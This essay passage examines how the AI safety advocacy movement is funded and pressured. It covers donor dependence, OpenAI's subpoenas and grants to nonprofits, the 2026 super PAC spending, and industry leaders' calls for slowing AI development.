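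Gates's November 2026 roundup is the widest survey of grassroots groups. Nobody independently checked the groups' claims, so their statements about budgets and needs are closer to grant applications than to financial accounts. Gates argues that grassroots work may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency. Having run a grassroots group may bias Gates toward this view, but the funding gap between PauseAI and Kairos gives it some support.

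Under its funding roadmap, PauseAI would use a mid-range sum to hire a press director and a policy director and to spend more on advertising and small grants. Its national and local chapters, which do most of the marching, would get more money only in the top funding scenario, above €1.2 million.

### What each kind of money does to continuity

A dominant donor can force a group to close by withdrawing its funding. Consider a hypothetical group that raises and spends $40,000 a month and has $240,000 in the bank. If it loses a donor who provides 70% of its income, it is short by $28,000 a month and runs out of money after about eight and a half months. If it instead has ten equal donors and loses one, it is short by $4,000 a month and can carry on for five years. The number of donors can therefore matter more than the size of the budget. But a group with ten donors has to write a report for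 each of them, while a single donor who understands the work can approve a grant over the phone.

Short grants make it hard for watchdog groups to keep staff. A group with money only until next spring can't honestly offer a two-year contract, and it loses some of its knowledge whenever a researcher leaves for a more secure job. In 2026 a commenter on a PauseAI fundraising appeal noted that the organisation had money only until October. He asked whether it had told its volunteers, who presumably wanted to know if the central staff they relied on would still be there in six months. PauseAI was still organising protests that autumn, so it evidently survived, but its leaders had spent part of the year looking for money.

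Gates thinks scarcity also gets groups used to hoarding what they have, so they hesitate to spend it when they should. A donor could reasonably answer that a group with enough money for six months should be careful.

**Restricted money** is money a group may use only for a stated purpose. It tends to pay for new work, since a donor can feature a new report in a newsletter but not the hours spent updating an old spreadsheet. Tax rules add further limits. American charities may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates, and Astral Codex Ten points out that some partisan organisations therefore can't take certain institutional money and need small donors. One commenter under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* had most of the money they wanted to give in a donor-advised fund, an account that normally pays out to American charities. PauseAI US is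 an American charity, while PauseAI's global body is a Dutch foundation, so the tax status of a donor's account could influence which of the two organisations got the money.

Unlike other movements, groups that scrutinize AI developers could also lose funding because the companies they watch lose value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that big safety donors such as Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash would hurt both the companies and their critics, and a successful campaign for a pause might do the same. Chen asked people who know the field how likely the frontier developers were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported that Claude had put it at 10% and said they would have guessed higher. Another commenter thought the lost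 funding might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less useful if AI had stalled.

In the near term, the problem may be too much money. In *The Flood* (July 2026), Leicht predicted that staff at the AI companies would soon be rich enough to spend large sums on policy, as their employers went public. He counted only a handful of organisations in Washington that could take the money, most of them with similar tactics and strong incentives to keep newcomers out. Anthropic had listed its shares by late November. A watchdog that depends on donations from Anthropic's staff has a conflict of interest, even if every donor wants it to be tough on the company.

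Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute, whose index gives Anthropic its best grade. Outside experts do the grading, so this isn't evidence of bias. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Inquirer that there was a real risk of people in AI safety "being too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt them. As a simple precaution, every scorecard could list its funders' shareholdings beside the grades.

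### Do donors tame movements?

Scholars have disagreed for decades about how rich patrons affect protest movements. According to resource mobilisation theory, outside money helps a movement grow. Others, including Piven and Cloward, argue that by paying for lawyers and offices, patrons draw people away from the disruption that had frightened the powerful.

In 1986, J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested these views on the black movement in the United States from the early 1950s to 1980. They compared the movement's activity over time, measured from newspaper reports, with private foundations' grants to movement organisations. If patrons had created the movement, the grants should have come before the protests. If patrons had bought it off, the grants should have caused protest to decline as they arrived.

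Foundations gave little to the civil rights movement until black churches, students and local leaders had built it and protest was well under way. They kept giving in the 1970s, after mass protest had died down. Most of the money went to professional organisations and to older, moderate ones, and little went to the groups that organised sit-ins. Jenkins and Eckert called this "channeling". The money pushed the movement towards litigation and other conventional work, but Jenkins and Eckert did not think the grants were the main cause of the decline in protest. Professional groups also helped enforce the new laws by going to court when an employer or a school board ignored them, although they couldn't replace the local organising that had won those laws.

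The timing is good evidence that foundations didn't start the movement. It is weaker evidence about whether they steered it, since nobody can observe what the NAACP, the oldest of the big civil rights organisations, would have done in 1970 with less money. Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as more radical ones got attention. Donors may have wanted to reward moderation, or they may equally have only just noticed the problem.

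Megan Ming Francis (2019) makes a stronger case that funders steer the groups they support, because she follows one organisation and one donor. In the 1920s the NAACP had made fighting lynching and mob violence its priority. The Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, was more interested in education and labour, and Francis argues that its money drew the NAACP towards the campaign against segregated schools, which she calls "movement capture". The legal historian John Fabian Witt replied that the NAACP's leaders were skilled strategists who used the fund for their own purposes. The campaign ended with the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation, so it was unusually productive even if it resulted from capture.

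The order was partly reversed in AI. Large donors paid for research and insiders years before anyone marched, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter two months before PauseAI was founded. After the alarm of summer 2026, though, new money went largely where Jenkins and Eckert would have predicted. In September, Coefficient Giving, which distributes Moskovitz's money, offered founders working on technical safety and its supporting infrastructure up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

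Donors can shape a movement just by choosing which groups have the money to hire. The Future of Life Institute, for example, wanted a pause in AI development before it had any reason to fund people who wanted one, so it wouldn't need to steer them. No one seems to have checked whether an AI group changed its demands after a grant, but that may be the wrong thing to look for.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

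In 2025 OpenAI demanded documents from several of its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas. The seven are the Midas Project and six groups named in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*: Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

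The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims in April 2025 accusing Musk of continued attacks, including a "fake takeover bid", and asked the court to stop him. Its lawyers suspected that others were helping him. In May they sent Attorney General Bonta a 13-page letter, which Obsolete obtained for *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. They mentioned Musk nearly twenty times and said that OpenAI's most powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial reasons. Not For Private Gain told Obsolete that it had no money from Musk or any other competitor.

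Questions about Musk's money were therefore relevant to a real case, and they had some basis for one subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Musk in 2015. Encode had filed a brief in December 2024 supporting his attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring. But The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI also asked for private communications about SB 53, then before California's legislature, and for The Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers. It is hard to see how a message to a state senator about safety reports would help OpenAI prove anything against Musk.

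OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence and uncover ties to competitors. He said that using a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena was standard, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. He was right that OpenAI had not sued anyone, despite Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI gets conspiracy brained, sues nonprofits*. The article reports that OpenAI wanted documents about Meta as well as Musk, and that Nathan Calvin of Encode had none to give.

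In a US federal case, a lawyer can subpoena someone outside the dispute without asking a judge first. The recipient can object in writing and then need not hand anything over unless a court orders it. Lawyers must also avoid imposing an undue burden on outsiders. These rules protect a group that knows them, but the group has to find a lawyer even to refuse. Calvin said a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's behaviour in the wider search for evidence. No court appears to have forced the groups to produce their correspondence about SB 53, or to have ruled on whether OpenAI sent the subpoenas to intimidate them.

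The clearest reported harm was to The Midas Project's ability to get insurance. Tyler Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*. A group that accuses large companies of breaking the law needs insurance because, without it, one libel suit could bankrupt the group even if it wins. Johnston suggested that making a critic uninsurable might silence it more effectively than frightening it. His is the only account of the refusals, and OpenAI may not have foreseen them.

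The groups also feared that the subpoenas would silence them, but there is little sign of this among the seven that received them. In February 2026 and again in September, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The five people who checked the restructuring agreements clause by clause all worked for Encode or Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, both of which had received subpoenas. Nobody can count the other groups that read about the subpoenas and decided to write about a different company.

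Publicity seems to have helped the targets' reputation. Current and former OpenAI employees criticised the company in public. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Samuel Hammond, who said that such tactics "ironically reinforce the need for robust transparency". He also found the theory of Musk funding funny because the Musk Foundation is notoriously stingy. But most of the coverage came in October 2025, after the governor had signed SB 53, so it can't have done much for the bill. None of the groups seems to have published its donations from before and after the publicity. The coverage brought The Midas Project sympathy, but if Johnston is right about the insurers, it also made the group lose its insurance.

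### Grants from OpenAI

OpenAI has also made friendlier approaches to non-profits. According to Obsolete, while OpenAI's lawyers were telling Bonta that critics served Musk's interests, its staff were emailing individual members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition to propose "a different kind of partnership". Such an offer can break up a coalition, because a member who privately accepts it has something to lose by signing the next joint letter. In this case, Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition, forwarded both documents to a journalist.

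In September 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing its restructuring, OpenAI invited community organisations to apply to a new fund. In December its foundation named 208 that would share $40.5 million, an average of just under $200,000 each. Few of the watchdogs have been offered money on such good terms, because the grants were unrestricted and could cover rent, salaries and other costs that ordinary donors dislike paying for.

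The documented effect is that 208 organisations have more money. Critics fear that some of them will now hesitate to sign a letter against OpenAI, as will other organisations hoping for a grant next year. Researchers could investigate this fairly easily by comparing what recipients and unsuccessful applicants said about OpenAI before and after the grants, but OpenAI would have to publish the list of applicants.

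Research on other companies gives the fear some support. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2021) studied the comments that American companies and non-profits send to federal agencies about proposed rules. After a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit was more likely to comment on the same rule as the company, and their comments were more similar. The companies may have picked grantees that were about to agree with them anyway. Even then, support that looks independent to an official reading the comments comes from an organisation with a financial tie to the company.

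### The super PACs

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it and wanted light federal AI rules in place of state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) puts its funds at $125 million and names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, interpreted the group's message to lawmakers as "Be afraid", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

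Supporters of regulation soon had a rival network, Public First. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
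| Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores's race is a better test. He wrote New York's RAISE Act, became Leading the Future's first major target, and lost in June, which is the outcome lawmakers had been told to fear. But his side outspent the network by nearly two to one, so it is unclear whether the network's money caused his loss.

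After that the threat weakened. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had backed out of giving a further $25 million. In South Carolina, industry-linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Bores called an alliance with the worst of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign", as quoted in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

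But Democrats were winning almost everywhere that night, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* is cautious about how much AI affected the result. In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more of them mentioned corruption, the cost of living, immigration and the war in Iran.

Watchdogs mostly fought the super PAC by trying to make its money embarrassing for politicians to accept. In April 2026, The Tech Oversight Project and 13 other organisations, including child-safety and disability rights groups, sent a letter asking Democratic members of Congress to disavow its support. They named five members, including Jimmy Gomez of California, who later lost his seat to Angela Gonzalez-Torres. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Guardrails Alliance, an AI-critical group, had spent money against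 Gomez, which probably contributed more to his defeat than the letter did. Other campaigners ran a petition, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, asking politicians to refuse money from the super PAC's network.

The publicity probably helped critics of the industry somewhat by making a donation a liability, though Bores still lost. Haworth worried most that lawmakers would keep quiet about AI to avoid becoming targets. That effect is the hardest to measure, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record, but Leicht did notice candidates avoiding the subject altogether after the early spending. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

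A watchdog that attacks Leading the Future's donors but ignores Anthropic's funding of Public First will find it hard to claim that it treats all the companies alike. By September, Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First's parent organisation, so a frontier developer was paying to elect the people who would regulate frontier developers. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had reached Public First's super PACs from undisclosed donors. Public First refused to name them, although it lists accountability and transparency as its top issue. Anthropic had earmarked its first $20 million for purposes other than federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors.

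### When company leaders agree with their critics

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. This was flattering for groups that had spent three years asking for a slowdown, but possibly dangerous, because open opposition from a company at least makes it clear that its critics are not on its side.

Many critics took the agreement as vindication. Astral Codex Ten was "very happy" with it but called it one step on a long road. The subject became harder to dismiss as science fiction. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi relays a story from Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn he had planned to meet one member of Congress, but about six came, with questions such as how much time was left.

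thezvi also rejects the idea that the warnings are marketing. Companies discourage their own staff from talking about extinction, and the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can. I think this is a good argument about the employees, who give up salaries and sometimes shares. It works less well for a chief executive, who gives up nothing by publishing an essay.

Public Citizen objects that expressions of concern are taking the place of binding rules. J.B. Branch raised this in late August, two weeks before Amodei's essay, when dozens of companies published a letter about AI-driven cyberattacks and asked governments to fund defences. He said a threat serious enough for urgent government action was serious enough for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability", according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*.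 He wasn't talking about the slowdown, but the same argument applies to it. Action Network's *STOP Funding All AI IPOs & NO AI Bailouts* makes the argument against Amodei directly, calling for a boycott of Anthropic's share sale and saying that campaigners can "see through the rhetoric".

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* uses the word "safetywashing" for safety work that makes a company look responsible while it carries on as before. Older movements had the same worry. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that the climate movement had learned not to let industry set the narrative. When an Australian PauseAI volunteer suggested guidelines for ethical investors, a colleague with experience in climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could use them for sham self-regulation, and gave examples from greenwashing.

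Later events support both sides. By early October Trump had announced that he wanted the companies to "self-police", so the executives' change of heart brought critics no binding federal rules. But according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva, the companies had been asking for federal and international rules, which doesn't look like a plan to avoid them. Still, a company can ask for a law it is confident it won't get. Brockman's decision in September to keep his $25 million is a little more persuasive, because it changed what the anti-regulation side could spend.

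The companies' most concrete proposal was a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reports that Hassabis wanted an organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, accused the big laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He competes with them, so he has his own reasons to object, but Public Citizen raises the same question about who writes the rules.

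The law generally requires US brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA can expel members, and the SEC supervises it. If a similar body for AI lacked these three features, its members could leave when a test went badly.
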